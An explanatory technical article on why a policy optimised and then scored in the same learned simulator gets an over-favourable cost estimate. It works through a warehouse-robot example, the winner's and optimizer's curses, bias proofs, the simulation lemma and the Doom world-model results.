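# Why a policy looks safer in the learned model it was trained in: the optimizer's curse in model-based policy evaluation

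## What does it mean to judge a policy in the model it was trained in?

Model-based policy evaluation estimates how well a policy, or decision rule, would perform without trying it out. An analyst fits a model to past records and runs the policy inside it. Often the analyst has already used the same model to find the policy, by searching for the one that does best in it. The estimate is then too favourable on average, because the search selects a policy partly for its real merit and partly for the model's errors about it. Decision analysts use the term "optimizer's curse" for this tendency of an option chosen for its good estimate to turn out worse than estimated. The effect is more serious when people treat the estimate as evidence that a machine is safe enough to switch on than when the estimate is a sales forecast.

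### A warehouse robot

Take a robot that carries shelves across a warehouse floor, among other robots and a few people. Its *policy* is the rule that says which action to take in each situation: whether to wait or go round when something blocks the aisle, how fast to take a blind corner. The warehouse has run for a year on an older policy and has kept *logged data*, which are records of the situations the robots met, the actions they took and what came of them. Suppose the operator counts one point for every emergency stop and a hundred for every collision. The *cost* of a policy is the total it can expect to run up over one episode, here a single shift, and lower is better. The operator will not accept a policy whose expected cost is above four points a shift. That ceiling is the *cost budget*. (Much of the literature maximises rewards instead. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed,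 so the results carry over once "highest" becomes "lowest".)

To find a better policy, the operator's engineers build a *learned simulator*, a model fitted to the logged data that takes the current situation and an action and predicts the next situation and the cost. By feeding each predicted situation back in as the current one, they can simulate a whole shift. Robotics researchers use the wider term "world model". *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a learned or partly learned model that predicts how the relevant aspects of an environment may evolve, given the history so far and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions. The paper describes a learned simulator as a world model that one can run repeatedly from start to finish.

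Models close to this already exist for real warehouses. For *DeepFleet* (2025), Amazon Robotics trained four of them on movement records from hundreds of thousands of robots. The best of the four learned from about five million robot-hours. The engineers tested it on seven days of held-out data from seven warehouse floors. When it predicted 60 seconds ahead, its estimate of the share of time that robots lose to congestion was off by 3.4 per cent. So far the engineers have tested the models only on prediction, though they write that they eventually want to optimise measures like this one. They measured the 3.4 per cent error on floors running Amazon's existing coordination software. A new routing policy would move the robots differently, so there is no guarantee that the error would be as small.

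### The usual procedure

With a simulator in hand, most engineers would go on like this:

1. Fit the model to the logged data, so that its predicted situations and costs match the recorded ones as closely as possible.
2. Optimise the policy inside the model. The policy steers simulated robots through simulated shifts, and a training algorithm keeps adjusting it in whatever direction lowers the simulated cost.
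3. Run the finished policy in the same model for many new shifts.
4. Report the average cost of those shifts as the policy's expected cost, and compare it with the budget.

The *training model* is the simulator in which engineers optimise the policy, and the policy's *own-model estimate* is the score they report from that same simulator. *Biases in In Silico Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods* (Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami, 2022) calls this the "plug-in" estimate and describes its use as common practice in the computer-aided design of molecules. Researchers fit a predictor to a sample of molecules with known properties, train an agent to propose molecules that score well on the predictor, and then grade the proposals with the same predictor. Most of the proposed molecules are new, so there are no measured values to compare with their grades.

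New shifts run at the end use the same model the policy was trained in, and only the random draws differ, so they are not an independent test. Running a million shifts instead of a thousand reduces the random error in the average but corrects none of the model's errors.

The habit extends beyond robots and molecules to management research. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimated a model from data, optimised a decision with it and reported the resulting gain. Of these, 53 computed the gain from a model, including 35 that used the same model that had produced the decision. Only nine of the 53 gave a confidence interval for the gain, and none of the nine intervals allowed for the optimisation. The sample comes from one journal, and a language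 model did the first round of screening, though the researchers read all the final candidates. Even so, 53 out of 55 leaves little doubt that computing the gain from a model is normal practice.

People have decent reasons to judge a policy in the model it was trained in. The direct alternative is to run the policy in the real world, where a warehouse operator would discover an unproven policy's collisions only when they happened. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on physical robots as often slow, expensive, hard to reset between attempts and potentially unsafe. Testing alone is slow too. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) cites 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trial runs of one robot-control system, or 2.4 minutes per run. After any change to the policy, the trials have to be repeated. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards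 Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medicine and education as fields where people learn policies from existing records because active experiments would be too expensive or unethical.

A learned simulator removes most of this expense, and using it only for training would seem wasteful. *Physical Canvas* (2026) presents a model that predicts what a robot would see and feel by touch. Its developers improve policies inside the model, which stays fixed while the policy changes, and also run policies in it to estimate their success rates. They compare these estimates with the results of real runs. This is a sensible check on the simulator, but it covers only policies that someone has run on a real robot, so it does not yet cover a policy that has just been trained in the model.

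### True cost, estimated cost and the gap

Some notation makes the problem exact. Write J(π) for the true cost of a policy π. If a shift has k steps, J(π) is the average of c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ, the summed costs of the steps, over endlessly many real shifts under π. Write Ĵ(π) for the same average when the learned simulator supplies the situations and the costs. Training searches the available policies for the one with the lowest estimate:

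π̂ = the policy π that minimises Ĵ(π).

(Real training algorithms stop somewhere near the minimum, which changes little here.) The own-model estimate is then Ĵ(π̂), the true cost of the same policy is J(π̂), and the quantity of interest is the gap between them:

gap = J(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂).

A positive gap means the policy's cost is higher on the warehouse floor than in the simulator. If the simulated cost is 3 points a shift and the real cost is 5, the gap is 2, and a policy that seemed to stay within a budget of 4 exceeds it.

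The hats mark whatever depends on the logged data. A different year of logs would have produced a slightly different simulator, and so a different π̂ and a different gap. The own-model estimate is biased in the sense that the gap is positive on average over all the logs the warehouse might have collected. The gap can still be negative for a particular set of logs, and an operator with only one set of logs and one policy cannot tell from the simulator whether it is.

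Kajino and colleagues split the bias into two parts, and the split is useful well beyond molecules. Imagine that the engineers could fit the same type of model to an unlimited supply of data from the same source, and let J∞(π) be the cost computed in that ideal fit. Then

gap = [J∞(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [J(π̂) − J∞(π̂)].

The average of the first bracket is the *reusing bias*, which comes from training and evaluating on the same finite data. The average of the second is the *misspecification bias*, which would remain even with unlimited data because the model cannot represent reality where the policy goes. For example, a simulator that models people as slow robots will make errors of the second kind however many years of logs it has. More data of the same kind therefore shrinks the first bracket but may not shrink the second.

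### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

Oil companies had this problem long before anyone trained policies in simulators. In the early 1960s, Atlantic Refining overbid in a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico and won virtually everything it bid on. Ed Capen, who worked in the company's research department, recalled in AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, that these wins put the company in financial difficulty for a couple of years.

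Every company that bids on a tract first estimates what the tract is worth. Some estimates are too high and some too low, and the winner is usually a company whose estimate was too high, even if the companies' estimates are right on average across all the tracts they bid on. Capen, Clapp and Campbell published this argument in 1971 and called the effect the winner's curse. *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper, turned their hypothesis into a formal model and supported it. In Thaler's (1988) classroom version, a teacher auctions a jar of coins to the students. The average bid will very probably be less than the coins are worth, and the winning bid will be more.

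Atlantic's first correction made things worse. Everybody had heard that the bids were too high, so the geologists lowered their estimates of success, the geophysicists shrank the targets, Campbell took off another 30 per cent or so, and Atlantic bought nothing at the next sale. The research department then simulated the bidding 20,000 times and concluded that the company should bid roughly 30 per cent of the estimated value, depending on the competition and the uncertainty. Economists have been less sure than Capen that the industry really fell victim to the winner's curse. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* notes that they have often hotly debated whether the effect exists. They accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether experienced bidders fail to allow for the effect.

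The same effect occurs without rival bidders, because a person who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate tends to pick one they have overestimated. Harrison and March (1984) called the difference between what a decision yields and what the estimate had led the decision maker to expect "postdecision surprise". In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that this surprise is a disappointment on average, even when the estimate of each option is unbiased on its own. They coined the term "optimizer's curse" and proposed a Bayesian remedy that pulls every estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. They define an option's "true value" as the value that an analyst with unlimited time, money and computing power would arrive at. A $50,000 consulting study gives only a noisy estimate of it.

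Their illustration uses three options, each with a true value of zero. The analyst's estimate of each option has an independent random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, so each estimate is unbiased. But the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, and the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. Since the option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is 0.85, or 85 per cent of the standard deviation of the errors.

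In terms of costs, suppose three policies have the same true cost. The lowest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations below their true cost. The general formula in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, shows why. The lowest estimate is too high only if all three are too high, which has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. In the other seven cases, the analyst reports a cost that is too low. The average error grows with the number of candidates, but more and more slowly. Smith and Winkler give 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

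The disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, because then only the errors decide the choice. Smith and Winkler also set the true values at −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and found that the disappointment falls as Δ grows. Their original figures for this were wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. The corrected disappointment is larger and falls more slowly as Δ grows. The original figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

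| Spacing Δ of the true values (in standard deviations of the error) | Chance of picking the truly best option | Expected disappointment, as first published | Expected disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When the options are spaced one standard deviation apart, the analyst finds the best one nearly three times out of four but still overrates the chosen option by about half a standard deviation. So a simulator can be quite good for choosing between policies and still give a poor estimate of the chosen policy's performance.

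These figures assume that the errors are independent, and in a simulator they seldom are. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one of the two estimates is too high 75 per cent of the time. If the errors always coincide, the figure drops to 50 per cent and the bias disappears. The optimizer's curse therefore depends on errors that differ between policies. A simulator that overstates every robot's braking distance by the same amount may penalise all policies about equally, and the search then gains little from that error. Training may compare millions of policies, but many of them are near-copies that share most of their errors, so a formula for independent options does not give the size of the gap.

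The direction of the bias is easier to establish than its size. Li and colleagues apply Smith and Winkler's result to policies learned from logged data. Even if an evaluation method is unbiased for every policy fixed in advance, the lowest estimated cost that a search finds with it will be too low on average, for any fixed amount of data.

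## Why is the estimated cost of the chosen policy too low on average?

An example with ten routes across the warehouse floor shows how picking the lowest of several unbiased cost estimates gives one that is too low on average. A short proof then covers the general case.

### Ten equally dangerous routes

Suppose the robot can reach the packing station by ten routes, and each policy sends it down a different one. The true probability of a crash is 0.2 per trip on every route, but the operator doesn't know that. The logs contain five trips along each route, and the simulator estimates a route's crash probability as the share of those five trips that ended in a crash. For any route the operator names before seeing the logs, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages 0.2 over all the logs the warehouse might have collected.

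The probability that all five trips on a route go well is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so roughly a third of the routes will look perfectly safe through luck alone. The probability that every one of the ten routes has at least one recorded crash is (1 − 0.33)¹⁰, or about 0.02. So with probability of about 0.98, at least one route has no recorded crashes, and the engineers choose it and report a crash probability of zero.

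In the remaining 2 per cent of cases, the best-looking route almost always has one crash in five trips, so its estimate of 0.2 happens to be correct. The lowest estimate therefore averages about 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.004. The true crash risk is 0.2 on every route, so the lowest estimate is too low by about 0.196 on average, which is nearly all of the true risk.

### The proof

Take any policy π′ that someone fixed before looking at the logs. The lowest estimate cannot be higher than the estimate for π′, because π′ is one of the candidates. This is true for every possible set of logs, so it is also true on average. Writing E for the average over all the logs the warehouse might have collected,

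E[min Ĵ(π)] ≤ E[Ĵ(π′)] = J(π′).

The equality on the right is the assumption that the model is unbiased for each fixed policy. Since π′ can be any policy, it can be the truly best one, and so

E[min Ĵ(π)] ≤ min J(π).

*Non-indexability of the Stochastic Appointment Scheduling Problem* (2017) gives the argument in this form for appointment schedules. The argument is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that the average value of a concave (downward-curving) function, such as the minimum of several numbers, is never more than its value at the average input. The proof does not require the errors to be normal or independent, and it holds for any number of candidates.

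Operations researchers call this result the downward bias of *sample average approximation*, the method of replacing an expected cost with its average over a sample and minimising that average. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (Dentcheva and Lin, 2021) explains that a decision optimised on a sample has to hedge only against what happened in the sample, while a truly optimal decision has to hedge against everything that could happen. For example, a route with five logged trips needs to have been safe only on those five.

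### An underestimate plus a bad choice

The proof compares the lowest estimate with the best cost that any policy could achieve. The operator will run the chosen policy, though, and that may not be the best one. Write π* for the truly best policy. The gap then splits into two parts:

J(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [J(π̂) − J(π*)].

The first bracket is how far the reported cost is below the best achievable cost, and the proof shows that it is at least zero on average. The second is the loss from choosing a policy that is not the best. It is never negative, because no policy has a lower true cost than π*.

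In the ten-route example every route is equally good, so there is nothing to lose by choosing badly and the whole gap is underestimate. Now make one route safer, with a true crash probability of 0.1, and leave the other nine at 0.2. The engineers still have five trips per route and break ties at random. They pick the safer route only about 18 per cent of the time, because so many of the others have clean records too. The averages work out as follows:

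| Quantity | Average crash probability |
|---|---|
| Estimate for the chosen route | 0.002 |
| True value for the best route | 0.100 |
| True value for the chosen route | 0.182 |

The estimated cost of the chosen policy is 0.180 too low on average. Of this, 0.098 comes from underestimating the lowest cost any route can achieve, and 0.082 comes from sending the robot down worse routes.

On average, then, the best achievable cost lies between the own-model estimate and the chosen policy's true cost. The own-model estimate is therefore useful for bounding the best achievable cost from below. *Probing-Enhanced Stochastic Programming* (2024) describes a classical method that solves the same problem on several independent batches of samples, averages the optimal values and uses their spread to obtain a statistical bound on the best achievable value. For costs, this is a lower bound, which even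 the best policy is unlikely to beat. An operator with a cost budget needs an upper bound on the cost of the policy that will actually run.

Ben-Haim proves Smith and Winkler's theorem with two inequalities that correspond to these two parts. Before any averaging, they give a result that holds for every model, biased or not:

J(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂) ≥ J(π*) − Ĵ(π*).

The gap for the chosen policy is at least as large as the gap for the truly best policy. So the own-model estimate can be too high only if the model also overstates the cost of the best policy, by at least as much. (If training stops a little short of the minimum, the guarantee weakens by the amount of the shortfall.)

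### More candidates, noisier estimates

With two equally dangerous routes instead of ten, the lowest estimate averages 0.105, and with five it averages 0.028. Each extra candidate is another chance of a lucky record. With only five trips per route the estimate soon reaches zero and can go no lower, so normally distributed errors, which have no such floor, give a better picture of how the bias grows. Suppose all candidates have the same true cost and independent normal errors with standard deviation σ:

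| Candidates | Average underestimate | Upper bound for any errors with standard deviation σ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 3.0σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 9.9σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 31.6σ |

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, quotes Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook for an average underestimate of about 2σ with 30 candidates. The underestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates M, staying a little below σ√(2 ln M). Even a million independent candidates would give an underestimate of only about 4.9σ. Under these assumptions, a very wide search does limited damage if σ is small compared with the cost budget.

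The right-hand column comes from a bound that van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, quotes from earlier work by Aven. For M candidates with unbiased estimates,

bias ≤ √( (M − 1)/M × the sum of the M variances ).

When all the variances equal σ², the bound is σ√(M − 1). It does not require the errors to be independent or normal. Two policies can reach it if their errors are always equal and opposite, one +σ and the other −σ, because the search then always picks the policy whose estimated cost is σ too low. Van Hasselt describes the bound as tight for independent estimates with identical distributions, but the table shows that ten normal errors of that kind produce only about half of it. The bound is a worst case and is usually too loose to be useful for a search over thousands of policies.

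A wider search often also makes each estimate noisier, because the same data must cover more options. Van Hasselt simulated a website that shows adverts to 100,000 visitors, where every advert has a true click rate of 50 per cent. With 1,000 adverts, each got only 100 views, and the highest observed click rate overstated the true one by more than 15 percentage points. The error is upwards because clicks are a reward, not a cost. The normal formula predicts about 16 points here, and less than one point for ten adverts with 10,000 views each. A second simulation had 300,000 visitors and true click rates spread evenly between 2 and 5 per cent. Reporting the highest observed rate was the most accurate of several methods with 30 adverts and the least accurate with 3,000. Packing more adverts into the same range makes them more alike, which adds to the bias.

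Picking the best-looking candidate favours those with the noisiest estimates, even when every estimate is unbiased. Yudkowsky, in *Goodness estimate biaser*, makes this point with ten plans whose estimates have low noise and ten whose estimates have high noise. In the route example, suppose the safer route, with its crash probability of 0.1, has 100 logged trips, and the other nine still have five each. The safer route will almost certainly have some crashes on record. At least one of the other nine will have a clean record 97 per cent of the time, so the engineers will nearly always choose a route that is twice as dangerous. The extra trips make the safer route less likely to be chosen. In a learned simulator, the estimates are usually noisiest where the logs are thinnest, so a search for low estimated cost tends to favour policies that go there.

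### What more data does

More logged trips make every estimate less noisy. With ten equal routes and a true value of 0.2, the lowest estimate averages about 0.12 with 50 trips along each route and about 0.17 with 500. This tenfold increase in trips shrinks the gap between the lowest estimate and the true value by roughly the square root of ten, or about a factor of three, just as it shrinks the standard error.

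The gap shrinks faster with more data when one option is clearly better. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, the expected disappointment is 0.54σ for three options spaced one σ apart. Four times as much data would halve σ, so the same options would be two of the new σ apart. The expected disappointment would then be 0.21 of the new σ, or about 0.1 of the old one. The error falls by a factor of about five instead of two because there is less noise and the noise changes the choice less often.

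For sample averages, the expected bias never grows when someone adds another independent record. *Probing-Enhanced Stochastic Programming* states this for a maximisation problem, and turned round for costs it reads

E[min Ĵ with N records] ≤ E[min Ĵ with N + 1 records] ≤ min J.

This again follows from Jensen's inequality. An average over N + 1 records is also the average of N + 1 averages that each leave out one record. A single policy used for all of these cannot have a lower average cost than separate policies, each chosen to suit one of them. Based on their numerical experiments, Dentcheva and Lin warn that the bias often shrinks slowly and can still be significant in large samples.

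### When the estimate is not too low

If the choice of policy does not depend on the model's errors, selection adds no bias. For example, if fire regulations prescribe one of the ten routes, the operator's estimate of its crash probability from its five trips will be noisy but right on average. The same is true if the engineers draw the route by lot.

The bias also vanishes when the best policy always has the lowest estimate. Suppose nine of the ten routes are blocked and the robot crashes on every trip along them, while the tenth has a crash probability of 0.2. The tenth route's estimate is then never higher than the others, so the engineers report it every time, and it averages 0.2. Van Hasselt proves that, when the estimates are unbiased, the lowest estimate is right on average if and only if every truly best policy has the lowest estimate with probability one. Whenever a best policy doesn't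 have the lowest estimate, the reported figure is below that policy's own estimate. When it does, the two are equal, so the reported figure is too low on average. If two policies tie for best, both must have the lowest estimate every time. Noisy estimates rarely meet Van Hasselt's condition, though a best policy that has the lowest estimate 98 per cent of the time comes close.

A model that overestimates costs can also cancel the bias, but only if it overestimates them by enough. Suppose the engineers don't trust clean records, so they add one imaginary crash and one imaginary safe trip to every route's log. A clean record now gives an estimate of 1/7, or about 0.14, instead of zero. The estimate for a route fixed in advance averages 0.286, well above the true 0.2, but the estimate for the chosen route averages 0.146, which is still too low. So a simulator can overestimate the cost of every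 fixed policy on average and still underestimate the cost of the policy that training selects.

Standard ways of fitting a model don't reliably produce cautious estimates either. Engineers usually *regularise* a flexible model, meaning they penalise complicated fits so that it doesn't fit noise. Bastani and colleagues note that this pushes estimates towards zero where data are scarce. If the model predicts collision costs directly, zero means no collisions, so regularisation biases the estimates towards too little danger for the manoeuvres that the robots have seldom tried.

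### Errors about what happens next

So far each estimate has been an average of recorded crashes, and unbiased for any fixed policy. A simulator that predicts situations step by step generally doesn't have that property. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, show why. Let r be the list of expected costs in each situation under the policy, and P the table of probabilities of moving from one situation to another. With a discount factor γ below one, which gives later costs less weight, the policy's total cost is

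r + γPr + γ²P²r + γ³P³r + …

The costs r enter each term once, so if P is known exactly, unbiased errors in r cancel on average. Errors in the probabilities P do not cancel, because P is multiplied by itself repeatedly.

Suppose a robot has to pass ten junctions and has a 0.2 probability of crashing at each, which would end the trip. The true probability of a crash during the trip is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89. The engineers would estimate 0.1 per junction from half of all possible logs and 0.3 from the other half, so their estimate per junction is right on average. The simulated probability of a crash during the trip is then 0.65 or 0.97, and the average of 0.81 is too low even without any optimisation.

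The estimated cost can also be too high on average. If a waiting robot has a 0.5 chance of moving on at each step, it waits two steps on average. Estimating that chance as 0.4 or 0.6 gives waits of 2.5 or 1.67 steps, which average 2.08. The direction of the bias depends on how the total cost curves as the probabilities change.

For a fixed policy this bias is usually small. Mannor and colleagues show that it shrinks like 1/N, where N is the number of records for the least-recorded situation and action that the policy uses. The standard deviation of the estimate shrinks only like 1/√N, so with enough data the bias is much smaller than the random error. They checked this on the records of a mail-order clothing company with 1.72 million customers. They sorted customers into 64 situations by how recently they had bought, how often, and how much they had spent, then estimated the value of the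 company's existing mailing policy from 250 separate portions of the data. The estimates averaged $28.65, with a standard deviation of $0.97. The full data gave $28.54, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The bias was a larger share of the policy's value when distant profits counted for nearly as much as immediate ones. With about 1.6 million records per portion, it was 0.12 per cent at a discount factor of 0.5 and 2.38 per cent at 0.996. Even at 0.996, the standard deviation was more than twice the bias.

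The bias was much larger after optimisation. At a discount factor of 0.98, the bias for the existing policy was 0.42 per cent. When Mannor and colleagues optimised a new policy on about the same number of records and checked it against the customers they had held out, the model overstated its value by an average of 6.3 per cent of the true optimum. The model had the same 64 situations in both cases, so most of the difference must come from the search, which favours actions whose estimated probabilities and profits happen to make them look better than they are.

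### Reusing bias and misspecification bias

The proof assumed that the model is right on average for each fixed policy. Few simulators satisfy this, because cost is nonlinear in P and no model can represent a warehouse perfectly. Kajino and colleagues split the gap in a way that does not need this assumption, because they compare the cost under the fitted model with J∞, the cost under an ideal fit to unlimited data.

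The reusing bias, E[J∞(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂)], is optimistic (zero or more) if the policy is exactly optimal in the fitted predictor and the fitted predictor equals the ideal fit on average over possible data sets, as it does at least for linear models. The proof is the earlier one with J∞ in place of J. Kajino and colleagues learn only the property of the finished molecule and assume that they know the steps by which the agent builds it. A warehouse simulator, however, must also learn what happens next, so its reusing bias is not guaranteed to be optimistic, although the search still shifts it in that direction.

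They also show that the reusing bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N records:

reusing bias = (A + ½B)/N + terms of order 1/N².

The number A measures how the policy and the predictor respond together to the same record, which is reuse in the ordinary sense. B depends only on the predictor and measures how the estimate curves as the data change. It remains even if the policy has nothing to do with the data. The name "reusing bias" is therefore slightly too narrow, because the bias also includes errors of the kind that Mannor and colleagues found for a fixed policy.

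The gap fell only like 1/√N in the ten-routes example because that example doesn't meet the assumptions behind the 1/N rate. Kajino and colleagues require the policy and the predictor to depend only on the proportions of different records in the data, and to change smoothly as those proportions change. They argue that common methods for training neural networks roughly meet these conditions. The choice between ten equal routes doesn't change smoothly, because one extra crash in the logs can switch it from one route to another. A training run that adjusts a robot's speed by small amounts may be closer to the smooth case, while one that chooses between two very different ways round an obstacle may be closer to the ten routes.

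Kajino and colleagues give an upper bound on the misspecification bias, E[J(π̂) − J∞(π̂)], rather than a rate. The square of the bias is at most the ideal fit's average squared error over the outcomes that the new policy produces. This error can be large even if the error over the logged outcomes is small, when the new policy produces outcomes that the logs don't contain.

The search also exploits the ideal fit's errors. Suppose the engineers have unlimited logs for the ten routes, but their simulator cannot represent pedestrians. It gives the correct crash probability of 0.2 for nine routes. For the tenth, which passes the canteen, it gives 0.05 when the true probability is 0.3. The engineers will choose the canteen route every time and report a crash probability of 0.05, although that route is the most dangerous of the ten.

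## How does training exploit the errors of a learned simulator, and how large has the gap been?

In the canteen example, the engineers chose from ten fixed routes, and the simulator was wrong about one of them. When engineers train a policy over many simulated steps, its actions determine which situations it encounters. Each update can therefore take the robot further into situations where the simulator's predictions are too favorable. The gaps researchers have measured range from about one percentage point to nearly the whole score.

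### How training finds the errors

Suppose the old warehouse policy always kept robots at least two metres apart, so the logs contain no closer passes. Keeping that distance sometimes forces a robot into an emergency stop, which carries a penalty of one point. Passing robots never collide in the logs, and the fitted simulator predicts no collisions at smaller distances either. The first training updates let robots pass at 1.9 metres, which avoids a few emergency stops and is probably harmless. This lowers the simulated penalty, so training keeps reducing the distance, to 1.5 metres and then to half a metre. By then real robots would be colliding, at a penalty of a hundred points per collision, while the simulated penalty would be at its lowest so far.

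The usual check on a simulator would miss this. Engineers compare its predictions with held-out data, which are logs they didn't use for training. But those logs come from the old policy too, so they contain no close passes either. The check is only as good as the logs' *coverage*, meaning how well they include the situations and actions that the new policy leads to. Statisticians call the change in the mix of situations from the old policy to the new one *distribution shift*.

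A model's accuracy can vary widely between situations, even within one set of held-out data. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, trained a model to predict the next message in a text game about household tasks. Its predictions were exactly right for 99.7 per cent of the messages that followed from what the player had already seen, but for only 26 per cent of those that revealed new objects. A policy that opens more cupboards would meet more of the messages that the model usually gets wrong.

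Training also changes how much each error counts, because the policy repeats manoeuvres that look safer in the simulator than they really are and drops those that look more dangerous than they are.

Errors also compound, because the simulator bases each prediction on the previous one. If each prediction has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong and a run never recovers from an error, about 37 per cent of runs are still correct after 100 steps. *WoVR* (2026) describes this problem in simulators that generate a robot's camera images. Errors early in a long run lead to images that look plausible but are physically wrong, and sometimes to a false signal that the robot has succeeded. Training then reinforces the actions that led to the false signal. To limit this, the developers start simulated runs from recorded moments near the decisive contacts, so the model has fewer steps to get wrong. The survey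 *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a simulator that stays fixed during training fails most often in the situations that a changed policy visits.

### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits how far small prediction errors can move the total cost. It applies to a model with finitely many situations and actions, under these assumptions:

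- The model and reality have the same costs and the same discount factor γ. Here each step costs between 0 and 1.
- The policy's choice depends only on the current situation.
- For every situation and every action, the model's probabilities for the next situation differ from the true ones by at most ε in *L1 distance*, the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next situations.

Jamieson's lecture notes on reinforcement learning derive the lemma from an exact identity. Written out step by step for costs, it is

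J(π) − Ĵ(π) = the average of γ·d(s₁) + γ²·d(s₂) + γ³·d(s₃) + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the situations the policy meets in the simulator. The term d(s) compares the average true future cost over the situations that really follow s with the average over those the simulator predicts. It is positive when the real next situations are worse on average than the predicted ones. Every simulated visit to a situation where d(s) is positive adds to the gap, and a training algorithm that lowers the simulated cost tends to increase those visits.

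With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the total cost is at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. An L1 distance of 0.01 means the model puts at most 0.005 of the probability on the wrong next situations. Each misplaced situation changes the future cost by at most 100, so d is at most 0.005 × 100 = 0.5. The weights γ + γ² + γ³ + … sum to 99, so the gap is at most 99 × 0.5 = 49.5. Stanford course notes state the lemma without the factor of one half, which would double the bound to 99.

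Even when a model is right at least 99.5 per cent of the time in every situation, the guarantee allows its cost estimate to be wrong by half the range of possible costs. The guarantee is weak mainly because errors really can be that large. Suppose that at each step a robot has a 0.005 chance of breaking down and blocking the aisle for good, which then costs one point per step, and that the simulator leaves breakdowns out. The L1 distance is 0.01 and the simulated cost is zero, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the true cost is 33.1.

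| Discount factor | Largest possible total cost | Bound from the lemma | Gap in the breakdown example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

A discount factor of 0.9 gives weight to roughly the next ten steps, over which the same error hardly matters. At 0.999, the bound is about five times the largest possible cost, so it rules nothing out. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) points out that the original bound becomes vacuous at commonly used discount factors and proves the tightest possible version.

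Typical errors do much less harm than the worst ones. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive a similar bound for systems without randomness and also account for errors in the predicted rewards. They tested it on 525 combinations of a task, a policy and a deliberately disturbed model. The bound held every time, and its median was about 65 times the actual gap, but in the worst cases the gap reached more than 99.9 per cent of the bound. The errors that training exploits aren't a random sample, so the median may be a poor guide to the gap they produce.

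*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies how simulators rank policies, not how large the gap is. It defines a simulator as exploitable if some policy beats another in the simulator but loses to it in reality. For policies that may change their behaviour over time, the paper proves that every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or ranks them all equally. A simulator that ties only some policies that differ in reality must therefore also reverse the order of at least one pair. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation cannot occur.

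The simulation lemma holds for every policy at once, including one that training selected because it performed well in the simulator. The operator can check the lemma's last assumption only for the situations and actions in the logs, but it must hold for all of them, including half-metre passes that no robot has ever made. If the operator could check it fully, the lemma would be an ideal safeguard.

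### Model error grows as the policy moves away

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) replaced this assumption with one that engineers can check. It assumes that the model is accurate in the situations that the data-collecting policy visits, and adds a term to the bound on the gap for how far the new policy departs from the data-collecting one. This term is large. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the model misplaces 0.005 of the probability in situations that the data-collecting policy visits, and the new policy chooses differently at most 5 per cent of the time. The bound is then about 2,100, even though the total cost cannot exceed 100.

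The bound is so pessimistic because it doesn't account for the model's ability to predict correctly in situations absent from its training data. To measure that ability, Janner and colleagues fitted a model to data from one policy, then kept optimising the policy without refitting the model. At each stage they measured the model's error on the situations the current policy visited. The error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but it grew more slowly for models fitted to more data, so extra data improved the predictions for nearby policies as well as for the original one.

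They used this result to justify short simulated runs that start from recorded situations, which leave errors little time to compound. They measured prediction error, which can make a policy's estimated cost too high or too low, so the growth curve does not show how large the gap is.

### The agent that stopped the fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) provides an early and unusually clear measurement of the gap, using a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train a neural network that predicts the next image, in compressed form, and whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model and also tested it in the real game. They repeated the experiment at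 five settings of the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's predictions are.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
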